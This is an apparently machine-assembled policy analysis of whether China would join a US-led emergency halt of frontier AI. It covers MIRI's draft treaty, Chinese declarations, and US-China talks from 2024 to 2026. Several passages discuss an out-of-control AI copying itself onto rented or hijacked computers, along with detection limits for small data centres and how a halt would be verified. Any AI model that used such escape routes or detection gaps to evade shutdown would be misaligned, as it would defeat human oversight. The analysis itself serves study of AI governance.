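# Would China cooperate in an emergency halt of AI? The evidence

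## What an emergency halt would ask of China

An emergency halt of artificial intelligence is a coordinated stop, within hours or days, to training and running the most capable AI systems because people believe one of them is out of control. A system is out of control when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut it down. Companies in the United States and China make most frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. If only American companies obeyed a halt, China's AI industry, the world's second strongest, would keep running, and the halt would not stop an out-of-control system on Chinese computers.

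In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. Their estimate concerns a long pause, but Chinese participation would matter at least as much in an emergency. Whether China would take part is uncertain, and all the evidence is indirect because the situation has never arisen. The evidence consists of official texts, talks between governments, the views of Chinese scientists, China's means and incentives, and its conduct in other emergencies.

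### Halt, slowdown and ban

People often discuss an emergency halt together with a slowdown or a ban, but support for one is poor evidence of support for another. A slowdown, which some US companies call "pacing", is a planned, agreed reduction in the pace of AI development outside an emergency, and governments could spend a year negotiating it. A permanent ban would forbid some class of AI systems with no end date. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its policy research distinguishes an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI at some later point, from a "halt", a long moratorium on frontier development. An emergency halt is closer to using the off switch at very short notice than to MIRI's "halt".

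A government that refuses a slowdown because it suspects a rival wants to preserve its own lead might still shut down an AI system that was attacking its power grid. A government might also praise a slowdown in speeches but have no way to stop AI systems overnight.

Slowdowns and bans aim mostly at training, but an emergency halt would also have to cover the use of existing models. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) point out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that once a dangerous system exists, limits on training do little, and authorities have to stop people (or the system itself) from running it. Businesses and the public use running models all day, so a halt would disrupt them from its first hour.

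An emergency halt could later turn into something closer to a ban. Barnett and colleagues describe a "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, in which world leaders do little until AI has caused substantial harm, respond to the emergency, and then build a worldwide system for monitoring the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Chinese leaders who were asked to stop for three days would have reason to wonder how long the halt would last.

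### Four acts of cooperation

To cooperate in a halt, Chinese authorities would first have to receive a warning and believe it. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has since spoken of a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. Public statements up to mid-November did not specify who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Getting Chinese authorities to believe a warning would be harder than delivering it, because the most convincing proof, such as logs of the system's behaviour,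 might also reveal how the model works or how the sender found out, and the sender may not want to share it.

Chinese authorities would then have to order companies and state laboratories to stop. The government has wide legal powers over its companies, but somebody must have the authority to use them within hours. Quartz (2026) reported in July that, according to a source, China would need about a month of internal consultation to decide which ministry officials to send to AI talks with the United States. This is weak evidence of how fast China could act in an emergency, because choosing a delegation is not urgent and top leaders can cut a consultation short. It does suggest that no single ministry was the obvious lead.

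After ordering the halt, China would have to keep its AI systems off while other states verified that it was complying. It would also have to deal with copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and with computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A government could do only some of this. If China believed a warning and quietly stopped its own laboratories but turned away every inspector, American officials would struggle to tell whether it had halted or refused.

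### A worked example: the MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that gives figures for what a halt might require. They wrote it as a standing agreement of unlimited duration, not as an emergency plan. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which the draft defines by the ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They acknowledged that the political will for the treaty did not exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to it.

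The halt would limit training by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes. States would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site, each with the power to refuse. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its developer could not lawfully train it again. People could keep running existing models under monitoring.

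States would also restrict research, because better methods can replace compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. The restrictions would cover research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread across scattered sites, better AI chips and better ways of making them. The limits on chip research would weigh heavily on China, which is building its own chip industry under US export controls, the rules that limit its access to advanced chips and chip-making tools. To check compliance, the US and China would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because it involves few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies worldwide have around 5,000 research staff in total.

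Chips are the easiest part to count. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an AI chip made by the US company Nvidia) and bring it into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is set at this level because they would need roughly a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements would then show what the chips were doing, and a technical body could rerun declared jobs to check that operators had described them honestly. New chips would be monitored from the factory onwards.

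The United States and China would be the initial members of the top body, an executive council that decides by consensus. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

An emergency would leave no time for a 120-day register. The parts of the draft that it would call on at once are these:

- The technical body can order a pause to a training run, or to a whole class of runs, when monitoring turns up worrying behaviour.
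- Operators must power chips off wherever the body cannot verify their use, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that the chips stay off.
- The head of the body can tighten the limits immediately, for 30 days, before the council has approved the change.
- A state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's call.
- A state must acknowledge another's complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

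Even these measures would fit an emergency badly. The pause order covers training but not systems already running. The power-off rule covers running systems, but it applies only when verification fails. Thirty-six hours is a long time to wait for an acknowledgement if a system is copying itself. Inspections need consensus on the council, so China and the United States could each block one on their own territory. If the council deadlocks, the draft would let a state sabotage or bomb AI hardware as a last resort to prevent superintelligence, and in an emergency the state could do so without trying sanctions first. China would have to accept in advance that a proportionate strike of this kind was not an act of aggression.

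The power to halt AI quickly also depends on slower preparation, because inspectors can confirm that chips are off only if they know where the chips are. Without a register of chips, each side would have to rely on its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think these could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. If an emergency came before the two sides had agreed on a register, the United States could perhaps confirm little more than that China's largest data centres had shut down.

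### Who would decide in China

AI policy in China starts with the Communist Party and the State Council, the country's cabinet, according to LexBlog. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan writes that real power lies with the Party, but warns that outsiders can only partly see the Chinese bureaucracy's internal politics. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has written and enforced most of the binding rules on AI. It is also the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the ministries, though the leadership never announced that role. The science ministry advises on where the technology is going, the industry ministry supplies technical support, and the foreign ministry handles AI diplomacy.

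None of these civilian bodies commands the armed forces, which answer to the Party's Central Military Commission, so an order from the internet regulator would not cover military computers. Stopping the whole frontier industry would almost certainly require a decision by Xi and the handful of leaders around him.

Sheehan also observes that the officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, and that powerful officials often lack the experience or inclination to talk. A warning given to a diplomat would still have to reach officials with the power to act on it.

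The developers that would have to carry out the order include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), ByteDance and state-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The researchers Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu argue that firms such as ByteDance and DeepSeek help to shape the safeguards on their own products, according to Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*. In an emergency the government would depend on the companies' engineers to know what to switch off.

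### Four cases

China's answer would probably depend on whose system had failed, and how clearly.

If an American company lost control of its model, the US government would want China to search Chinese networks for copies, and perhaps to switch off Chinese models that might have the same flaw. China would have to accept disruption because of a rival's mistake, and its companies could gain ground by continuing to work while American ones were halted. China's main reason to help would be fear that the system might spread.

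If the failing model is Chinese, Beijing has a very strong reason to stop it and needs nobody's permission. Cooperation would then mean telling other governments early and letting them check that the model had stopped, which would require admitting the failure to a rival.

If an AI system has spread in both countries, neither can solve the problem alone. Barnett and colleagues think a shutdown is technically fairly straightforward while the copies are in a few known data centres, but that tracing copies on personal computers or hijacked machines might be effectively impossible. Their measures for slowing the spread include identity checks on services the system might use, such as cloud computing, online finance and freelance work platforms. For the worst case, they suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid. Both governments would have to impose such measures at home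 at roughly the same time.

In the last case, American officials warn that a system may be out of control but cannot prove it, or will not share the proof. Chinese leaders would have to consider whether the warning is a mistake or a trick to stall Chinese developers. This may well be the hardest case, and it could realistically happen, because the early signs of a loss of control could easily look like an ordinary fault or a cyberattack.

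### How to weigh the evidence

Much of what governments say about AI safety requires no sacrifice from them. A costly signal is a statement or act that would require a sacrifice from a state unwilling to cooperate, which makes it informative. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, how strongly a signal suggests willingness depends on how much more likely a willing state is to send it than an unwilling one.

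*Illustration, with invented numbers.* Start from a 30% chance that China would cooperate. Suppose China makes a statement that a willing state would make 95% of the time and an unwilling one 90% of the time. The new probability is

(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 ÷ 0.915, or about 31%.

Now suppose that China instead does something that a willing state would do 40% of the time and an unwilling one only 10%:

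(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.12 ÷ 0.19, or about 63%.

Even ten of the easy statements would raise the estimate only from 30% to about 42%, and only if they were independent, which stock phrases in official speeches are not. Silence can be stronger evidence. If China declined to make a statement that nearly every state makes, the estimate would fall from 30% to about 18%. If China did not perform the demanding act, the estimate would fall less, to about 22%, because most willing states would not have performed it either.

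In practice, it is hard to tell which policies an unwilling state would also have adopted. China requires companies to test AI models before release, but for most of the past five years, as Sheehan explains, its internet regulator focused on the political content of what models produce. A government with no interest in a joint halt would have had its own reasons to require such tests, so they are weak evidence that China would be willing to join one, though they may have given it some of the means to do so.

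## Declarations, plans and speeches by the Chinese government

Official statements are the most plentiful evidence of China's attitude to an emergency halt, and the easiest for China to produce. Since 2023 Chinese leaders and diplomats have said many times that people must keep AI under control. One of them spoke of a "stop button" and another of brakes. But in its main texts on international AI governance, China has not committed to stopping a system in an emergency or named an office that could order a stop. These texts address other governments, but China also has guidance for its own developers, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework.

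### The texts of 2023

The clearest official reference to stopping AI came from Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations. At a Security Council briefing in July 2023, he called for testing AI throughout its life cycle so that humanity has "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments" (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). He also asked for ways to warn of risks and respond to them, and said leading companies should avoid developing or using technologies that might do serious harm.

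A developer could build a working stop button into every model without any governments agreeing on when to press it. Zhang did not say who would press it, or whether China would do so at another country's request. Zhang left each country free to build a system of AI governance suited to its own conditions. Zhang also attacked "a certain developed country", clearly the United States, for building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' technology. The proposals, which Zhang called "preliminary observations", do not bind China.

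The Global AI Governance Initiative had higher-level political backing. Xi Jinping announced it on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for China's overseas development programme, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Five days later, China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

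The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) lists what countries and developers "should" do. Research and development organisations should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. Governments should sort AI systems by risk so that they can respond quickly. The Initiative has no passage on stopping a system. It favours consensus-based decisions and a "gradual approach" to governance. These would suit an emergency badly, but the ministry was describing how countries should write rules and probably did not have emergencies in mind.

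In November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain, China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries. The signatories wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The two main sources of risk they listed were deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intended.

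The words "loss of control" appear not in the declaration but in a separate statement, in which the UK government, as chair, reported that participants considered this risk particularly pressing. The declaration China signed uses milder wording and is not binding. Its signatories "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their safety plans, and they qualified their intentions with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. They did not discuss halting a system. China's participation still has some value as evidence, because China accepted a description of frontier risk drafted at a summit organised by a close American ally.

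### From Shanghai to Davos and back

China uses its annual World AI Conference in Shanghai to publish texts on AI governance. In July 2024 the conference issued the Shanghai Declaration (Thome 2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*). "Maintaining AI safety" was one of the declaration's five headings, listed after "promoting AI development".

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Party's top leadership body, spoke about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, while answering a question after the main speech. According to the official summary, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), he compared AI policy to driving on a motorway, where a driver who doubts the brakes will not feel safe pressing the accelerator. *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI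 global governance* (Cao, 2025) quotes the remark in nearly the same form.

Ding compared safety to brakes that let China drive faster. The comparison supports investment in safety, but it is little evidence of whether China would halt its AI development because another country had lost control of AI. Ding also warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. This is closer to an argument for restraint, since it describes the race itself as a hazard. Ding added that China would not engage in "excessive international competition" and that it already had robust rules for managing AI.

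Ding called for strong rules agreed by all countries as a remedy, and pointed to the United Nations, which had "played an effective role in managing nuclear safety and biosecurity". Nuclear agreements often provide for inspectors, but the summary contains no proposal for inspecting AI.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. It has 13 points, most of them about spreading the use of AI. The parts of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) that touch safety are these:

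- Point 5, on open-source software, calls for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, alongside the free flow of "non-sensitive" technology.
- Point 8 asks international standards bodies and industry to speed up technical standards, including for security.
- Point 9 asks public bodies to assess regularly the safety of the AI they use in services such as health care and transport.
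- Point 10 is the only one devoted to safety. It calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, more research into interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), and ways of tracing misuse. It also promotes sharing information about AI safety risks and threats, and developing emergency responses to them.
- Point 11 supports two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
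- Point 12 encourages leading AI countries to build platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments.
- Point 13 encourages companies from different countries to cooperate on safety in particular fields.

Points 10 and 12 are the most relevant to a halt. A government that wanted a hotline for AI emergencies could cite point 10 as its mandate, and the mutual recognition of safety tests in point 12 would give American and Chinese experts some practice in judging each other's evidence. But the plan contains no deadline, no definition of an emergency and no responsible office, and it leaves open whether an emergency response could include shutting a system down. It is addressed to "all parties", so it places no more duties on China than on anyone else.

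### Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026, Xi attended the Shanghai conference for the first time. His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), contains the strongest wording on AI risk that a Chinese leader has used in a public address. He called for laws, technical monitoring, and "early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control at all times, and said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

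Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies traces this wording to a January 2026 study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading committee, where Xi warned about losing control of future technologies in general. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists published by DigiChina at Stanford University, Arcesati writes that the Shanghai speech was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. Before that speech, on 8 July, Xi told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this remark as a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

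Xi did not mention halting or pausing AI systems. He also did not make clear whether countries should respond to emergencies separately or together. The phrase "to forestall loss of control" refers to prevention, and an emergency halt becomes necessary only after prevention has failed or seems about to fail.

The speech was far more specific about development aid than about safety. In it, China promised to offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, help 30 countries use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings, and set up cooperation centres with six regional groupings over the same period. Outsiders can check whether China delivers these, but the passages on safety contain no comparable promises.

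Other officials gave safety less prominence. Ten days earlier, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, Sun Xiaobo, had briefed the press on the conference. The ministry's account of the briefing, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), covers development, solidarity and aid to poorer countries, and does not mention safety. On the day of Xi's speech, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and other departments released an action plan for international cooperation. Its eight areas include data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

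The speech's audience at home may matter as much as its audience abroad. Cai Qi, whose Party commission oversees the internet regulator, and Ding both attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Chinese officials cite phrases from the leader's speeches as authority for their own work, so an official who wants to prepare for an AI emergency can now quote Xi.

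### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The main institution to come out of these texts is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 (Geopolitechs, 2025), and representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). Eight more countries, among them Vietnam and Iran, signed at the end of that month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). In November China became the first country to ratify the agreement (Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026). WAICO's aims include wider access to AI as well as safe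 and ethical AI (RCC, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026), but the foreign ministry has said that China will concentrate on practical cooperation and on building skills and capacity in developing countries. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) notes that no major Western democracy was among the founders, and describes two interpretations of WAICO, as a rival to the UN's work on AI or as a complement to it. WAICO would be of little use in an emergency halt in either role, because the United States is not a member and none of the published aims involves ordering or checking a shutdown.

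### What China has signed and declined

China's record of signing other countries' texts is a partial check on whether its own are sincere. China has been selective about what it signs, especially on military AI, while a government that wanted only to look responsible might sign every text that required no sacrifice. None of the texts in the table is legally binding.

| Text | Date | China | United States |
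|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action on military AI, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US-led Political Declaration on military AI | 2023 | Did not join | Joined |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI | May 2024 | Did not join | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul | September 2024 | Did not join | Endorsed |
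| Paris summit statement on AI | February 2025 | Endorsed | Declined |
| Pathways to Action on military AI, A Coruña | February 2026 | Declined | Declined |
| New Delhi Declaration on AI | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

On civilian AI, the exception is the Seoul ministerial statement, which China did not join. The ministers there went further than the Bletchley signatories and listed AI systems evading human oversight among severe risks. China's absence is mildly discouraging, although governments often stay out of a text because of who drafted it. China's signature on the New Delhi declaration is very weak evidence. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations behind the declaration, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that it contained no concrete commitments.

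Declarations on military AI matter because a complete halt would have to cover military computers. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a list of 20 principles, according to Dawn. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". More countries joined later, but China is not on the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). China turned down a request for openness about its armed forces that already allowed exceptions for national security.

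The United States also declined to join the declaration. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, observes that this was the first outcome document in the series that neither country supported. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China's delegate spoke of openness and closer cooperation at the summit, and that a reporter for the state newspaper *Beijing Daily* attributed the American refusal to strategic considerations. A joint halt that included military systems would therefore require a kind of openness that neither government has accepted in a voluntary text.

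### What recurs beside safety

Chinese officials rarely mention safety alone. In the same texts, they repeatedly make four other demands, each of which would affect how China reacted to a request to halt AI.

The 2023 Initiative gives all countries an equal right to develop AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", and Xi warned in 2026 against "creating new historical injustice" in AI. A halt of a few days would hardly infringe this right, but one that became a lasting limit on training would, because it could keep countries in their current order, with American companies ahead. Chinese negotiators would therefore probably press early for an end date.

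Open source, the free release of software and models, also appears in nearly every text. It makes a halt harder to carry out, since no government can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Analysts differ on how firmly China is committed to it. Matt Sheehan thinks Xi's single line on the subject in July 2026 merely restated existing policy, according to Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026). Kristy Loke, writing in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, considers openness the centre of Xi's strategy. Graylin, in the same collection, notes July press reports that the authorities were considering restricting exports of China's most advanced models, even though the heads of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no pressure to close their models.

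Zhang, Ding and Xi all endorsed a central role for the United Nations. The UN gives China a forum where developing countries are in the majority, but it works slowly. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in July 2026, almost three years after China's Initiative. If Beijing insisted on UN approval for a halt, it would come too late. Beijing's agreement with Washington on an alert channel suggests that it does not insist on going through the UN for everything.

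Other governments at the UN share China's preference for development over safety. The July dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Graylin reports that most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments put capacity building ahead of it.

The demand about national security is the most likely to cause trouble in an emergency. Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He said this directly after a sentence on early warning and emergency response. The 2023 Initiative similarly opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. Chinese officials have US export controls in mind, at least in part. If American officials asked for a halt but withheld their proof on security grounds, Chinese officials could object by quoting Xi.

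### What "control" means

How strong the safety passages are as evidence depends on what three Chinese words mean. Officials have long said they want technology to be *kěkòng* (可控), "controllable". In the DigiChina forum, Arcesati explains that this can refer to political control, cybersecurity, or a preference for domestic technology over foreign. The word Xi used for loss of control, *shīkòng* (失控), is newer in speeches about AI, and Arcesati thinks it probably means AI systems going wrong. The word for "safety", *ānquán* (安全), also means "security".

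Two hypothetical cases show how much the meanings can differ. A chatbot that began to criticise the Party would alarm a censor, but it would not justify an emergency halt if its owner could still switch off its servers at any moment. If a model copied itself onto rented computers abroad while still giving politically harmless answers, that would be a real emergency, and officials who checked only its answers could miss it.

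If "controllable" means free from foreign control, a joint halt could look like a threat to controllable AI, because it could give American inspectors a say over when Chinese data centres run. A Chinese official who sincerely supports controllable AI could oppose the inspections for that reason.

In his speech, Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, meaning roughly those that arise inside the technology and those that follow from its use. Arcesati sees the distinction as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, described human control mostly as preserving human judgement and power. That is a broader and vaguer concern than being unable to switch off an AI system. Arcesati concludes that it is still unclear whether China's leaders fear misaligned AI as the international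 safety community understands it.

### Rival readings of the record

MIRI, the organisation behind the draft treaty, gives the most favourable reading. Its three-page memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026) presents twelve entries as evidence of a desire to coordinate "on the problem of AI". Seven cover government statements and agreements, including most of the texts described here and a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden on nuclear weapons. The other five come from China's AI safety association and individual scholars.

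The memo shows that Chinese officials have repeatedly called for international rules on AI. Over three years, an ambassador, a vice premier, a premier and the president all did so, and the president referred openly to loss of control. This record makes it hard to argue that Chinese leaders have never considered the problem.

MIRI's memo is a poor basis for estimating what China would do because it includes only supportive statements. It quotes Zhang on the stop button but omits the attack on the United States. Its quotation from Xi on emergency response ends one sentence before the complaint about national security. It also omits the Seoul and A Coruña texts that China did not sign. MIRI campaigns for an international agreement, so it has a reason to emphasise that China might join one.

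*Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), in the Australian defence policy publication The Strategist, takes the opposite view, calling China's efforts "largely self-serving" and aimed at catching up in technology and exporting illiberal values. Even if this is true, it leaves open whether China would cooperate in a halt, because a government can shut down a dangerous system for entirely selfish reasons.

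The DigiChina contributors fall between these positions and disagree on how much changed in 2026. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Lu says leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of a speech or mention it in a list, but Xi gave it a prominent place. Lu thinks this is because Chinese models once lagged too far behind for frontier risks to seem urgent, whereas now they are close to the frontier and China needs to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

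Other contributors emphasize different parts of the speech. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects real consequences at home, such as more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish, but thinks Beijing will keep competing vigorously. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, reads the conference mainly as an appeal to developing countries. If Costigan is right about the audience, the speech is weaker evidence of how China would treat a warning from Washington.

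The sharpest disagreement is between two of the analysts who attended the conference. Paul Triolo calls Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and reports that a leading AI safety researcher joked that they could have written Xi's remarks. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means information control. Graylin therefore expects proposals about loss of control to get little support, and thinks joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI would do better.

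Triolo and Graylin could both be right. Triolo draws mainly on the speech and on China's growing community of safety researchers, while Graylin draws mainly on people close to the agencies that write and enforce the rules. Regulators usually take time to adjust to a new phrase from China's leaders. Graylin's evidence is more worrying for a halt in the near future, because those agencies would help judge whether a warning was serious.

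### How much weight the texts can bear

Most of these statements are weak evidence, because the Chinese government could easily make them whether or not it intended to cooperate. Xi's 2026 wording is somewhat better evidence, because a leader with no interest in the problem could have repeated the older phrases.

*Illustration, with invented numbers.* Suppose that a leader willing to join a halt would make such a speech 60% of the time, and an unwilling one 45% of the time. Starting again from a 30% chance of cooperation, the new probability is

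(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.45) = 0.18 ÷ 0.495, or about 36%.

Someone who accepts Lu's explanation should change their estimate by less than this. If China now talks about safety because its companies want foreign customers, a government unwilling to join a halt would have nearly as much reason to make the speech as a willing one.

China's silence about halting AI is also weak evidence. The United States and Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration, which contains no promise to halt anything, and few governments would publicly commit to shutting down a leading industry. The silence would be stronger evidence if other major AI powers had promised to halt and China had refused to do the same.

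China's statements would be far more informative if it named the office that receives foreign warnings, promised to report a loss of control on its territory within a fixed number of hours, or agreed to let outsiders confirm that a data centre had shut down. Each of these would be risky for a government that did not mean to cooperate, because other states could quickly find out whether it had kept its word.

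The existing texts may still affect what China does by setting priorities for its officials. Arcesati suggests watching whether Xi's speech leads to more technical research on safety or only to tighter regulation of the industry. More research would help Chinese experts recognise a true warning. Tighter regulation could give the state more power to order a stop, but it would not help officials judge when to order one.

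## Talks between the two governments, 2024 to 2026

China's answers to specific requests from the United States, a rival, are better evidence than its leaders' declarations on AI, which are addressed to the whole world. No American administration is publicly known to have asked China to join an emergency halt. American officials have asked for smaller things: talks about AI risk, a promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, a channel for warning of AI incidents, and human involvement in military decisions that use AI. China publicly agreed to the first three, but the two governments' accounts differ on the fourth.

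| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Compared approaches to AI safety; raised China's misuse of AI | Discussed AI risks and global governance; objected to US restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| New York, September 2026 | Proposed alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security | Held dialogues on "AI-related issues" |
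| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People must always take part in military decisions that use AI | AI must always remain under human control |

### Geneva, May 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The first round took place six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the Party's foreign affairs office, the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. Most of the Chinese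 civilian bodies that handle AI policy therefore took part, but their leader was a diplomat responsible for relations with America. The Chinese list included no military body.

Before the talks, American officials told reporters that they did not expect a joint result and would not negotiate over limits on technology exports. Afterwards the White House called the talks candid and constructive. It said the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry also called the talks constructive, but said its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The ministry repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

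In August 2024, after Biden's national security adviser visited Beijing, the Chinese government said a second round would take place at a suitable time. None had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025, and neither government explained why. The American election, new US chip controls in December 2024 and the tariff confrontation of spring 2025 probably all contributed. The format can't have helped either, because the Americans had ruled out the subject the Chinese most wanted to discuss, and Yang's department had no authority over AI developers. This fits Sheehan's observation that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power.

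China let the dialogue lapse without formally refusing to continue it. That is still discouraging, because an emergency halt might become necessary while the two governments are quarrelling about something else. China has broken off contact over such disputes before, suspending separate talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

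Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House announced that both leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's summary included the same commitment. By contrast, the two governments did not both publish what Bessent reported from Shenzhen two years later.

American officials needed about a year to obtain China's commitment in Lima to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the California summit of November 2023, newspapers reported that the two presidents would make such a pledge, but they did not. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022. Six months later, China agreed to a narrower version. The three Western powers had promised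 human control over all actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so China could let an AI system interpret radar data or recommend targets as long as a person gave the final order. If the system wrongly reported incoming missiles, it could mislead that person without violating the statement.

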